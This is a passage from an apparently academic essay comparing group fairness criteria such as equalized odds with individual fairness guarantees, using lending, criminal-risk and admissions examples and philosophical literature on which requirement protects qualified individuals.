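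The reply is weakest against selection within a group, because the expected cost depends on the same cells as equalized odds. If the lender accepts 15 of group B's 30 qualified applicants, its costs are the same whether it accepts 15 men or a mix of men and women. Aiming for accuracy protects the women only indirectly. The lender does not know who is qualified, so if women's applications are as informative as men's, rejecting all the women would force it to lend to riskier men. But suppose group B's women have thin credit files because their families' past loans were in their husbands' names. The lender might then find few women who look safe, and the cheapest rule that satisfies equalized odds could accept only men.

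A lender that aims for accuracy has a reason to accept the safest applicants, since rejecting them is normally bad for business. Favier and Calders prove that this aim does protect strong candidates under equal opportunity, which equalizes only true positive rates. The lender can always get the best result with one cutoff per group, so it never has to pass over a stronger applicant for a weaker one in the same group.

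With equalized odds, however, the lender may have no choice. Suppose again that it can accept 80% of qualified applicants in group A at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 50% in group B. To match the groups at a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, it has to lower group A's true positive rate without lowering its false positive rate. Raising group A's cutoff would lower both, so the lender must reject some high-scoring members of group A and accept some lower-scoring ones.

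Each cutoff gives a group one pair of rates, and the pairs for all cutoffs form the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the two groups' curves do not meet, no pair of cutoffs can satisfy equalized odds, except by accepting everyone or no one. Favier and Calders credit Hardt and colleagues with showing that every other rule that satisfies equalized odds must then cherry-pick. An accurate lender would usually do this by lottery. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) gives a credit-score example in which two white applicants have the same 50% chance of a loan, although one is 6.6 times as likely to default as the other.

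The rule in the blue and green example of crossed groups predicts no better than a coin toss, because it jails half of the people who would reoffend and half of those who would not. Kearns and colleagues therefore tested whether fairness gerrymandering also occurs in models trained to be accurate. They used four datasets to predict violent crime in American communities, passing the bar exam, students' course performance, and incomes of at least $50,000. They trained one set of models to make as few errors as possible while equalizing false positive rates across the groups defined by each protected attribute separately. They then searched for subgroups, defined by several protected attributes together, whose false positive rate was far from the overall rate.

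In three of the four datasets, these models did much worse on such subgroups than models trained to protect subgroups. In the fourth, the bar exam data, the two did about equally well. Tightening the single-attribute requirement also narrowed the subgroup gaps in every dataset except the one on students. Some of the remaining gaps were small. In the student data, for example, the best single-attribute model left a gap equivalent to two percentage points for a subgroup making up a tenth of the population.

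The experiments are limited evidence about equalized odds because Kearns and colleagues equalized only false positive rates and measured the results on the data they had used to train the models. But the experiments show that gerrymandering can occur unintentionally, even when models are trained to be accurate. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes the problem as pervasive and says it affects several common methods for making models fairer, including post-processing, which changes a finished model's decisions without retraining it.

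### Which abuses of parity survive

The accuracy reply also depends on the lender wanting to predict well. Dwork and colleagues do not assume this, and describe their approach as "fundamental skepticism" toward the company making the decisions. They cataloged abuses that a fairness requirement should prevent. The table shows whether equalized odds prevents each of them, along with two further examples from their discussion of parity.

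| Practice | Does equalized odds prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Openly giving a group worse outcomes | Yes, if the group's error rates end up different. No, if the lender favors other members of the same cell to make up for it |
| Doing the same through features that reveal group membership | As above |
| Redlining, or refusing service to certain neighborhoods, often because the residents are poor or people of color | Only if the lender does not make up for it elsewhere |
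| Cutting off any segment of the population in which the group is overrepresented | Only if the lender does not make up for it elsewhere |
| Choosing unqualified members of a group to give it a bad track record | Mostly, but a bad record can arise anyway |
| Rejecting an outstanding member of another group to deflect charges of bias | No |
| Looking for talent in the wrong part of a minority group | Yes, if it means missing more of the minority's qualified people |
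| Targeting a subset of a protected group | No |

A lender can redline a neighborhood and still satisfy equalized odds by accepting enough people from elsewhere. Suppose 15 of group B's 30 qualified applicants live in one poor neighborhood. The lender refuses everyone there and accepts the other 15, along with 7 unqualified applicants from elsewhere in group B. It has then accepted 50% of group B's qualified applicants and 10% of its unqualified ones, the same rates as for group A. Equalized odds makes redlining harder, because the lender has to find enough qualified members of group B in other places, but it doesn't help people in the neighborhood the lender refuses to serve.

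The company that wants to avoid people with AIDS can also adapt, by balancing its refusals with people without HIV separately among the qualified and the unqualified. Both error rates then match, even though the company refuses every qualified person with AIDS.

Equalized odds does more to stop the self-fulfilling prophecy. A lender can no longer choose qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B. But group B can get a bad track record even if the lender has no such plan, because group B's borrowers still default more often than group A's when the error rates are equal. A lender that looked only at defaults might conclude that it should avoid group B. Cherry-picking can have a similar effect. Favier and Calders describe a company that hires the weaker of two young candidates of the same age. A colleague who already believes that young people are lazy will then see the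 new employee's poor performance as confirmation.

Dwork and colleagues call the rejection of an outstanding candidate "reverse tokenism". A bank that faces a complaint from someone in group B can point to an obviously stronger applicant from group A whom it also rejected. That rejection lowers group A's true positive rate from 30 in 60 to 29 in 60, but the bank can restore the rate by accepting another qualified member of group A. The rejected applicant is not in the group the requirement was meant to protect. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) notes more generally that the better-qualified people passed over because of a group requirement may come from either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group.

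## The case for a requirement on groups

Equalized odds allows a lender to treat some qualified members of group B far worse than others. Defenders can grant this and reply that the requirement is meant to prevent a different wrong, treating people worse because of their group.

### Two complaints a rejected applicant might have

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden distinguishes being unfair to someone from being unfair to them because of their group membership. An interviewer who rejects a candidate over poor eye contact may be unfair to that candidate, but the unfairness is not due to group membership if eye contact has no connection with race, sex or any similar trait. Hedden suggests that the second kind of unfairness requires group membership to cause or explain the treatment, perhaps indirectly, by causing another trait that the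 decision maker acts on. He doubts that a test based on motives would work for algorithms, since it is unclear that they have any.

Suppose the lender accepts half of the qualified applicants in each group and rejects a qualified applicant in group B. She has lost a loan she would have repaid, and she may complain that the lender used poor data or read her file carelessly. But the lender rejected qualified people in group A just as often, so the rates are no evidence that her group counted against her.

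Suppose the lender accepts 80% of group A's qualified applicants and still only 50% of group B's. At group A's rate, 24 of group B's 30 qualified applicants would have loans instead of 15. Nobody can say which nine people lost out, and each of the 15 rejected files may contain something the lender could cite as a reason. The loss is visible only when the groups are compared, so a reviewer who looked at one file at a time could miss it.

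Hedden himself rejects equalized odds because he thinks a fair rule can have different error rates in different groups. His distinction also shows a weakness in the defense. He notes that a decision maker can treat one person worse because of race while benefiting the group on balance. If the lender rejects one qualified member of group B out of prejudice and makes up for it by accepting another, the first applicant has the complaint that equalized odds was supposed to address. Comparing rates would miss this discrimination because it doesn't lower the group's average.

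### What an average chance is worth to one person

If an applicant knows only that she is qualified and belongs to group B, the group's true positive rate of 50% is a sensible estimate of her chance of getting a loan. But the rate is an average, and most applicants know more than that. If she has a thin credit file and knows that the lender rejects most people with such files, she should estimate a much lower chance, and knowing that the average is the same in both groups won't reassure her much.

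Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, accept that equal error rates do not equalize individual chances. They compare the prospects of a "generic member" of each group, someone known only by group and outcome. They contrast this with the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to a good that they cannot share equally, fairness requires giving each the same chance of it, as a lottery does. Broome's requirement is much stronger, and hardly any algorithm that sorts people by their features could meet it.

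Another individual standard is equal protection, which the philosophers Di Bello and O'Neil proposed for criminal trials. Under this standard, no innocent defendant should run a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants facing comparably serious charges. According to *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), this principle avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates but conflicts with moral intuitions in some common situations, such as when the feature used for prediction is an effect of the protected attribute. The paper therefore proposes a version of equal protection that takes causes into account.

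The average matters more to people who do not yet know their own details, such as a teenager in group B who is deciding whether to train for a profession. If employers accept 50% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in every group, training raises her chance of a job by 40 percentage points, the same as for a teenager in group A. She therefore has the same reason to train, unless she already knows that employers turn away people like her. A matching true positive rate also matters to a neighborhood or a family with many applicants, since it affects how many of them get loans. These benefits are real, but no particular qualified adult can claim one.

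### Unequal errors as unequal concern

A second defense treats error rates as evidence of how much a decision maker cares about each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of it to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) and to the philosophers Babic and Johnson King (2025). A court must decide how many harmless people it is willing to jail to catch one more reoffender. If it accepts many false positives per missed reoffender among Black defendants and few among white defendants, it seems to value the liberty of harmless Black defendants less. Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

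But equal concern does not produce equal ratios or equal error rates. Suppose a default costs a lender four times what it earns on a good loan, so the lender breaks even on applicants who are 80% likely to repay and accepts anyone above that. Two new groups, C and D, apply, with 100 people in each, and the lender knows each person's exact chance of repaying. In group C, 50 people have a 90% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. In group D, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 70% chance. The table shows the expected results.

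| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Would repay but rejected | 5 | 35 |
| Would default but accepted | 5 | 5 |
| True positive rate | 90% | about 56% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 25% |

The lender weighs both kinds of mistake the same way for everyone, yet it makes one false positive for every false negative in group C and one for every seven false negatives in group D. Its decisions also violate equalized odds. Hellman concedes that unequal ratios only suggest unfairness, because the ratio depends on the base rate as well as on how the decision maker weighs the errors.

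Equal concern for people in different groups can call for unequal error rates. An excessive bail demand may harm a poor defendant more than a rich one. The philosopher Robert Long argues that when errors harm one group more than another, a decision maker who gives equal weight to those harms should set a different threshold for each group. A court that followed his advice might aim for a lower rate of false alarms in the disadvantaged group.

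The philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) focus on a model's effect on society rather than the decision maker's attitude. They see a model as unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They consider this especially serious when past injustice causes the lower accuracy, because endorsing the model then reinforces that injustice. Their criticism would likely apply to a lender that identifies 80% of the qualified applicants in group A but only 50% in group B because generations of exclusion left group B with thin credit records.

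This argument supports better predictions for group B more directly than it supports equal rates. If no reasonable effort would improve those predictions, the lender does not meet Lazar and Stone's condition for unfairness but still violates equalized odds. And the lender could satisfy equalized odds by making worse predictions for group A, which would not help group B. Injustice can also persist without any errors. In the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020), the legal scholar Ben Eidelson argues that where merit is unjustly distributed, an accurate procedure reflects the existing injustice and may aggravate it. On his account, this concern grows as predictions improve, even as gaps in error rates disappear.

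### Grant's revised criterion

The philosopher David Grant argued in 2023 that equalized odds is a requirement of procedural fairness, provided that we redefine "qualified". Procedural fairness concerns how an institution reaches its decisions. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, likewise distinguishes it from distributive justice, which concerns who ends up with what. A criminal trial is the classic example of what John Rawls called an imperfect procedure. A correct verdict exists independently of the trial, but no trial can guarantee reaching it, so we can ask whether the risk of a wrong verdict is spread fairly.

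On the standard definition, borrowers count as qualified if they later repay. In Grant's version, whether someone is qualified is already settled when the decision is made. Some qualifications are categorical, which a person either has or lacks. Others are dispositional, and depend on whether a person's objective chance of doing something, such as repaying or reoffending, is on the right side of a threshold. Equalized odds then requires that people who are in fact qualified have the same expected rate of acceptance in every group, and likewise for those who are not. The procedure can introduce chance, for instance in how it gathers and processes data, even if the algorithm follows fixed rules.

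This change solves the problem with groups C and D. If the threshold is 80%, the 50 people in each group with a 90% chance of repaying are qualified and everyone else is not. The lender accepts all the qualified people and no one else, so it satisfies the revised criterion. The 35 people in group D who had a 70% chance and would have repaid no longer count as wrongly rejected. Hedden's main counterexample, in which a rule predicts coin tosses from the known biases of the coins, fails against the revised criterion for the same reason.

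Grant's positive case draws on a problem he calls evidentiary unfairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are good risks struggle to show it. Living in a poor neighborhood predicts default, and a resident who would reliably repay may have nothing on file to set her apart from her neighbors. Grant adds that some accepted risk factors for reoffending in effect measure how much legitimate economic opportunity a person has had. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) supports the same point with an argument about prediction. Bias can come from missing data as well as from the data themselves, because uncertainty makes it harder to identify equally qualified people in different groups.

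To see why this might favor a requirement on errors, suppose ten applicants live in a poor neighborhood. Five have a 95% chance of repaying and five have a 45% chance, but the lender cannot tell them apart and gives them all a score of 70%. On average seven of the ten would repay, so the score is accurate for the neighborhood as a whole. With a cutoff of 80%, the lender rejects all five good risks. In a rich neighborhood with the same mix of people but better records, it can identify the five good risks and accept them. The scores in both neighborhoods would pass a test of whether they match repayment rates, but the lender would violate Grant's criterion because good risks in the two places have completely different prospects.

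The strongest objection to the revised criterion is that it lacks the easy test that made equalized odds attractive, because an auditor can observe whether a borrower repaid but not how likely the borrower was to repay. Grant accepts that we cannot always know whether a procedure is fair by his standard. The criterion also requires a theory of objective chances for human conduct. If past events had already determined whether someone would repay, her chance would be 0% or 100%, and the revised criterion would be equivalent to the standard one. Grant calls the nature of such chances a vexed issue and points to theories that would let his criterion work.

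Two further limits matter more for qualified individuals. Grant argues largely from judgments about examples and leaves open why fairness should require equal error rates. His criterion also averages over each group, so a lender can still favor some of a group's good risks over others.

### Equalized odds as fair chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari come closer to the missing explanation. Their principle, fair equality of chances, uses three variables. J is whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, such as need or desert. U is the benefit or harm a person receives from the decision. G is the person's socially salient group, meaning a group such as a race or sex that shapes how people deal with one another across much of social life. A procedure meets the principle if, for any two groups g and g′ and any value j,

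E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j),

where E is the expected value. In words, people with equally strong claims must have the same expected benefit regardless of group.

To get equalized odds from this, let the decision be the benefit (U = Ŷ) and let the outcome be what justifies it (J = Y). The expected value of a yes-or-no decision is just the probability of a yes, so the equation becomes

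Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = g′, Y = y)

for y = 1 and y = 0, which is equalized odds. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. If the children who would otherwise drop out are the ones with a claim to the money, and the money is the only benefit at stake, those children should have the same chance of receiving it whatever their race. Children who would stay in school anyway should also have the same chance of receiving it by mistake.

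Under other assumptions, the same principle supports sufficiency instead of equalized odds. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that advises amateur drivers whether it is safe for them to race. The benefit is survival, and they suppose that a recommendation to race is what gives a driver a claim to survive. Fairness then requires that drivers who receive the same advice have equally good odds of survival in every group. They concede that their moral theory here is somewhat unusual, and that the conditions for either requirement may rarely hold in practice. One reason is that the recorded outcome may not be what justifies unequal treatment, as *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) points out.

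Where equalized odds does apply, it can seem to favor one group. Suppose 50 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 white children would drop out, and in each group the city pays for 80% of the children who would drop out and 20% of the others. It then pays for 50 Black children, 40 of whom would have dropped out, and 32 white children, 16 of whom would have. Among the children it leaves out, 20% of the Black children will drop out, compared with about 6% of the white children. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent favoritism toward white families is counterintuitive, but reply that violating either requirement has counterintuitive results, so a moral argument has to decide between them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives them some support by arguing that, in ordinary hiring, people do not think such a mismatch between assessments and outcomes entails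 unfair bias.

The argument depends most on the idea that inequality between socially salient groups matters in itself. Suppose a court convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. Loi and colleagues expect readers to find this unfair even if the disparity is caused by some other factor that reliably correlates with race. If the court instead convicted more innocent people born on odd dates than on even ones, they would call the wrongful convictions unjust but not necessarily the procedure unfair. So they are not persuaded by counterexamples such as Hedden's, which use groups with no social significance.

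A critic can object that an innocent man convicted because of his birthday loses as much as one convicted because of something correlated with his race. Hedden finds it far from obvious that we owe fairness to groups at all. Loi and colleagues rely on intuition and on how well the principle fits other cases, and do not offer a deeper argument for the importance of groups. Shalom Chalson raises a different challenge in the abstracts of the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, arguing that machine learning can create new groups that suffer systematic injustice even though they were not socially salient beforehand.

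At the same workshop, Sune Holm raised an old objection to theories that value equality, the leveling-down objection, against the equal opportunity requirement of Hardt and colleagues. He argued that it seems absurd for a definition of fairness to prefer an algorithm that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Equalized odds has this problem when the lender turns away 18 qualified people in group A to match its poor results in group B. One could answer that fairness is only one consideration and that a decision maker may sometimes sacrifice it. Loi and colleagues leave room for this, and suggest exploring a version of their principle that would maximize the prospects of the worst-off group instead of equalizing them across groups.

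### Do group and individual fairness conflict?

The defenses so far treat fairness between groups and fairness to individuals as separate concerns. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns argues that they can express the same principles. Researchers usually justify individual fairness by the maxim of treating like cases alike and group fairness by egalitarianism, a common version of which objects to disadvantages that people did not choose. But applying the maxim requires deciding which features make two applicants alike, and that decision can take unchosen disadvantage into account.

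Binns gives the example of a college that believes members of one group face obstacles that lower their SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The college could use a group requirement, such as equal acceptance rates or equal error rates. Or it could use an individual requirement and treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to one from the other group who scored 1600. An applicant from the other group who scored 1550 and lost a place to the one with 1500 might complain that the college passed over a better candidate. Binns thinks the real dispute would be about whether the 100 points reflect disadvantage, and that justifying either kind of requirement depends on the answer.

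He also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals. A model that satisfies it still gives the same result to everyone with the same features, based on how similar people behaved in the past. If justice means considering each case on its own, without generalizing, neither kind of model provides it. Individual fairness then differs from group fairness mainly in using much smaller groups.

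Binns's argument is persuasive when a complaint compares people from different groups, because a disagreement about past disadvantage could explain the complaint, but it is less convincing when both people are in the same group. Equalized odds can force a lender to pass over a strong applicant for a weaker one in the same group. Both may have had the same disadvantages, and everyone may agree which is the better risk. Further discussion of moral assumptions would not remove this conflict, though better data might.

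### Treating the rates as evidence

Many of these objections apply only if equal error rates are supposed to define fairness. Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that satisfying or violating a fairness criterion is at most evidence of fairness or unfairness, much as Hardt and colleagues warned about equalized odds. He observes that auditors treat these criteria as necessary conditions, so they take a violation to show that a system is unfair. Developers treat them as sufficient conditions when they train a system to satisfy one and then consider it fair. Both assumptions have counterexamples. Whether satisfying or violating a criterion counts as evidence in a given case depends on the system's task and on what the people involved know about the background.

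His main example is COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared scores in Broward County with later arrests. It found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have been labeled high risk, and presented this as a sign of bias. Fleisher argues that someone who knows how the score works and how local police make arrests may have good reason to take this gap as a sign of unfairness, but that the gap alone does not prove the score is unfair.

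Background knowledge changes how strongly unequal error rates count as evidence of unfairness. The lender with groups C and D has true positive rates of 90% and 56%, which strongly suggest discrimination when taken alone. An investigator who learned that the lender knew everyone's exact chance of repaying, and used one cutoff, would have little reason to suspect it of discrimination. If the investigator instead found that the lender had hardly any records on group D, the same rates would point to a serious problem. Hedden can agree with this much, since he allows that unequal error rates may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

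A similar idea has appeared in American lending law. Courts applying the doctrine of disparate impact have long looked at gaps between groups in outcomes such as loan approval rates. *The Arity of Disparity* proposes also measuring "validity disparities", or gaps in how closely those outcomes track characteristics such as creditworthiness. A lender that approved two groups at equal rates could then still have to explain why its decisions tracked creditworthiness more closely in one group than in the other.

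Fleisher's proposal makes equalized odds easier to defend but less useful to someone writing a rule. A regulator who learns that a gap of ten percentage points is some evidence of unfairness still does not know whether to fine the lender. The gap can also lose its value as evidence once a lender tries to close it. If a lender identifies a smaller share of the qualified applicants in group B than in group A, the gap is a useful warning that its data on group B are poor. If the lender then closes the gap by doing worse in group A, an auditor who looked only at the rates would have no reason to ask about those data.

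## The case for guarantees to individuals

Using error rates as evidence still does not help a person whom the lender rejects when the group averages match. Supporters of individual fairness want a requirement that protects that person directly. When the lender accepts only men from group B, for example, a rejected woman from that group would have grounds for complaint if the lender had promised her the same chance as a man with the same financial record.

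### Similar chances for similar people

Dwork and colleagues express this promise as a limit on how differently a decision maker may treat two people. Someone first assigns each pair of applicants x and y a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1, which is small if they are alike for the purpose at hand, such as repaying a loan. The decision rule M then gives each applicant a probability for each possible decision. For every pair, the rule must satisfy

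D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, the chances of a yes and of a no differ by the same amount, so the requirement becomes

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

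where p(x) is x's chance of acceptance.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One family is wealthier, but wealth is irrelevant to who should get in, so the distance between the applicants is only 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 90% chance of admission and the other 70%. That gap of 0.2 is twenty times what individual fairness allows for applicants this similar.

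Statistical distance can be small even when one person is much more likely than another to get a rare outcome. If one person has a 1% chance of a loan and another has a 2% chance, the distance is only 0.01, although the second person is twice as likely to get the loan. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer another measure, based on the ratio of the two probabilities. At a distance of 0.1, no decision can be more than about 1.105 times as likely for one person as for the other.

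The requirement also rules out many sharp cutoffs. If a lender accepts everyone with a credit score of at least 700 and rejects everyone else, a single point can raise an applicant's chance from 0% to 100%. Suppose each point of difference in credit score adds 0.02 to the distance between two applicants. Their chances can then differ by at most two percentage points for each point of score, so going from certain rejection to certain acceptance takes at least 50 points. Within that range, the lender has to decide partly by lottery. Fleisher cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a similar principle in law would forbid useful cutoffs, such as a minimum driving age.

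Many rules can satisfy the requirement for the same distances, so the lender still has a lot of freedom. Dwork and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the rule with the lowest expected loss. In their main example, an advertising network sorts website visitors into 66 categories, and Capital One uses the categories to choose which credit card to show each visitor. If the network's sorting satisfies the requirement, so does any choice Capital One bases only on the categories, because further processing cannot widen the gap between two people's chances.

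### What similarity does and does not protect

If the measure of distance between applicants ignores sex, a man and a woman with the same financial record must have the same chance of a loan. The lender can no longer accept group B's qualified men while rejecting equally promising women. A measure that ignores addresses also prevents redlining. The bank that rejects an outstanding applicant to deflect charges of bias must treat similar applicants almost as badly.

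This protection depends on what the measure counts as a difference. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, notes that even open discrimination can satisfy individual fairness if the measure counts people as dissimilar because they belong to the protected group. The women whose families' past loans were in their husbands' names could also lose out if the measure treats a thin credit file as a real difference.

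The requirement allows some bad treatment under any measure. A lender can give everyone an equally low chance of a yes. It can also reverse all its decisions, because swapping each applicant's chances of a yes and a no leaves every gap between applicants unchanged. Equalized odds also allows both. Because the requirement limits only the size of a gap, a stronger applicant can have a somewhat lower chance of a yes than a weaker one.

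The requirement also does not guarantee equal treatment of groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that it ensures demographic parity between two groups only if the groups are close in Earthmover distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the members of one group, on average, to make it match the other. If the measure places groups A and B far apart, the lender may accept most of one and few of the other.

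### Never favoring the less qualified

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, compare people by merit. Under their rule, a less qualified person never has a better chance than a more qualified one. If q(x) is x's true quality, then for any two applicants

if q(x) ≥ q(y), then p(x) ≥ p(y).

Joseph and colleagues call this weakly meritocratic fairness. It is weak because the decision maker must not favor the worse applicant but does not have to favor the better one, so a lottery among all applicants satisfies it.

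The rule against passing over someone for a less qualified applicant can be applied to a decision maker who is still learning. In each round, a lender sees new applicants, picks some of them, and learns the outcomes only for those it picked. Standard learning algorithms sometimes pick an applicant who looks weaker to gather information. These picks become rarer over time, but the total number of people passed over for someone less qualified can still be large.

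The fair algorithm calculates an interval for each applicant that very probably contains the applicant's true quality. It must give applicants the same chance of being chosen if their intervals overlap or are linked by a chain of overlaps. Suppose the intervals for three applicants' chances of repaying are 50–65%, 60–75% and 70–85%. The last interval is entirely above the first, but both overlap the middle one, so all three applicants have the same chance of a loan. With more data, the intervals shrink, and the lender may start to favor the applicant with the highest one.

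This caution costs the lender money. Its total loss, compared with a lender who knew every applicant's quality from the start, grows roughly as d × k × m × √T, where d is the number of features, k is the largest number of applicants in a round, m is the number it picks and T is the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average loss per round is about a tenth as large. Joseph and colleagues considered allowing a small fraction of unfair rounds, but saw no way to do so without permitting discrimination against a correspondingly small population.

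The merit rule prevents several abuses that the similarity requirement allows. A lender may not swap its approvals and rejections, because unqualified applicants would then have better chances than qualified ones. It also may not pass over applicants with long, spotless records in favor of marginal ones. The rule still allows a lender to reject everybody.

### Equal error rates for single individuals

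The rule's connection with equalized odds is clear if quality is just the yes-or-no outcome Y. Two people who would both default are then equally qualified, so neither may have a better chance of acceptance than the other. The same is true of two people who would both repay. Kearns and colleagues point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that this amounts to equal error rates across groups of one person each. The false positive rate of a group made up of one unqualified person is that person's chance of acceptance, with any randomness coming from the decision rule.

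Under equalized odds, the lender had to satisfy only two equations when setting 200 applicants' chances of getting a loan. Under the merit rule, the lender chooses two numbers: one chance for all 90 qualified applicants and another, no higher, for all 110 unqualified ones. Equalized odds then holds for any groups, including women in group B or people from a particular neighborhood. In a court that followed this rule, every harmless defendant would face the same risk of jail.

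But such a rule is hard to satisfy in any useful way. Suppose two applicants submit identical files, and one would repay while the other would default. The lender cannot tell them apart, so it must give them the same chance of a loan. The first applicant must also have the same chance as every other qualified person, and the second the same chance as every other unqualified person. A single such pair therefore forces the lender to give everyone the same chance, regardless of what is in their applications.

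Joseph and colleagues avoid this result by defining quality as the expected outcome for someone with the applicant's features. They assume that a fixed linear formula connects features to quality, and that the lender can learn it from experience. They acknowledge that the rule is not guaranteed to correct for past inequities or for inaccurate or biased data. If a woman is reliable but her thin credit file doesn't show it, her quality under this definition is the average for people with files like hers, so she may still lose out to someone no more reliable than she is. Fleisher adds that oppression affects who acquires merit, so a method that rewards merit will probably reproduce biases that fairness research is meant to reduce.

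### Who supplies the measure of similarity

The similarity requirement needs someone to specify how alike any two people are, though it doesn't need a formula for their true quality. Dwork and colleagues call specifying this measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organization to propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that lenders and colleges already use such measures, often without publishing them. They also mention a cardiology project that helped doctors find similar past patients, though it did not provide the kind of measure they need.

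An obvious measure of how similar two people are may be a bad one. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that comparing credit scores looks objective but could encode past discrimination. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who look very different but may have similar features with respect to stroke. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) says that choosing a measure generally requires deep knowledge of the field, but uses ordinary geometric distance for simplicity.

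Kim and colleagues reduce the amount of judgment required. They ask a panel of experts to rate a small random sample of pairs, and compare averages over many sets of pairs. For each set S, the average difference in predictions must satisfy

average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where f(x) is the prediction for x, on a scale from −1 to 1, and τ is a small allowance. The number of ratings required grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the experts can protect a very large collection of sets with a manageable sample.

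The strength of the protection depends on the choice of sets. If the only set pairs everyone in group A with everyone in group B, and group A has better credit overall, a lender could treat unqualified members of group A better than qualified members of group B. Smaller sets can isolate the qualified members of both groups. Suppose the average distance in one such set is 0.02 and the allowance is 0.03. The average difference in predictions is then at most 0.05, so at least three quarters of the pairs must differ by less than 0.2, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular pair.

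Researchers have recently tried to learn the measure of similarity from simpler questions. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask judges whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third. Their algorithm uses the answers to learn a Mahalanobis distance, which weights differences in features and accounts for how features combine. They prove that the algorithm converges quickly to the true measure, and in their experiments, fairness under the estimated measure was enough for similar fairness under the true one. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses networks of people whose similarity is only partly known. Other researchers have studied how to use a measure once it exists. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites 2025 work by Waller and colleagues on better ways to measure individual fairness, and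 by Zhang and Sun on training deep models with provable guarantees.

Eva doubts that there is a principled way to choose the similarity measure. A machine learning model could identify the features that best predict the outcome and define similarity by them. But that model might be unfair, and testing it with the similarity requirement would require another measure. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features and so produce different measures of similarity. Dwork and colleagues suggest giving people a say in how the decision maker compares them with others. Eva replies that someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a measure that does not detect racial bias.

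Eva prefers a group requirement called base rate tracking, under which the gap between two groups' average risk scores must equal the gap between their base rates. It needs no measure of similarity between individuals, but it conflicts with equalized odds, because an imperfect rule that satisfies equalized odds always makes the gap in scores smaller than the gap in base rates. Base rate tracking also allows someone to swap the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group, since the group's average stays the same. Eva answers that many such swaps would violate other group requirements, such as equal error rates. This answer works when a lender swaps qualified applicants for unqualified ones, but not when strong applicants lose out to marginal ones and all of them would repay.

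### Fleisher's objections and the best reply

Fleisher argues that similar treatment cannot define fairness, even when we have a measure of similarity. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but applicants capable of succeeding there can rightly complain. The same is true if the designers of a risk score raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Fleisher is unconvinced by the reply that these cases are unjust but not unfair, partly because fairness concerns whether a decision maker can justify how it treats people. The cases count against defining fairness as similar treatment alone, but they do not favor equalized odds, which also allows a college to reject everyone.

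He also doubts the judges who would supply the measure. Averaging more of their answers reduces random error, but it will not remove a racial bias if most of them share it. This objection applies to the method of Olson and colleagues, whose guarantee assumes that answers vary randomly around a true measure.

A deeper problem is that the measure needs moral judgments about fairness before anyone can use it to test for fairness. Fleisher compares two universities that train algorithms on past admissions to select students who will succeed. One algorithm learns to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university, like the college in Binns's example, adjusts test scores to offset disadvantage, here the disadvantage Black applicants face. Each algorithm can satisfy the similarity requirement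 under some measure that takes race into account. Calling the first university less fair than the second requires judging which uses of race are acceptable, and the similarity requirement doesn't help make that judgment.

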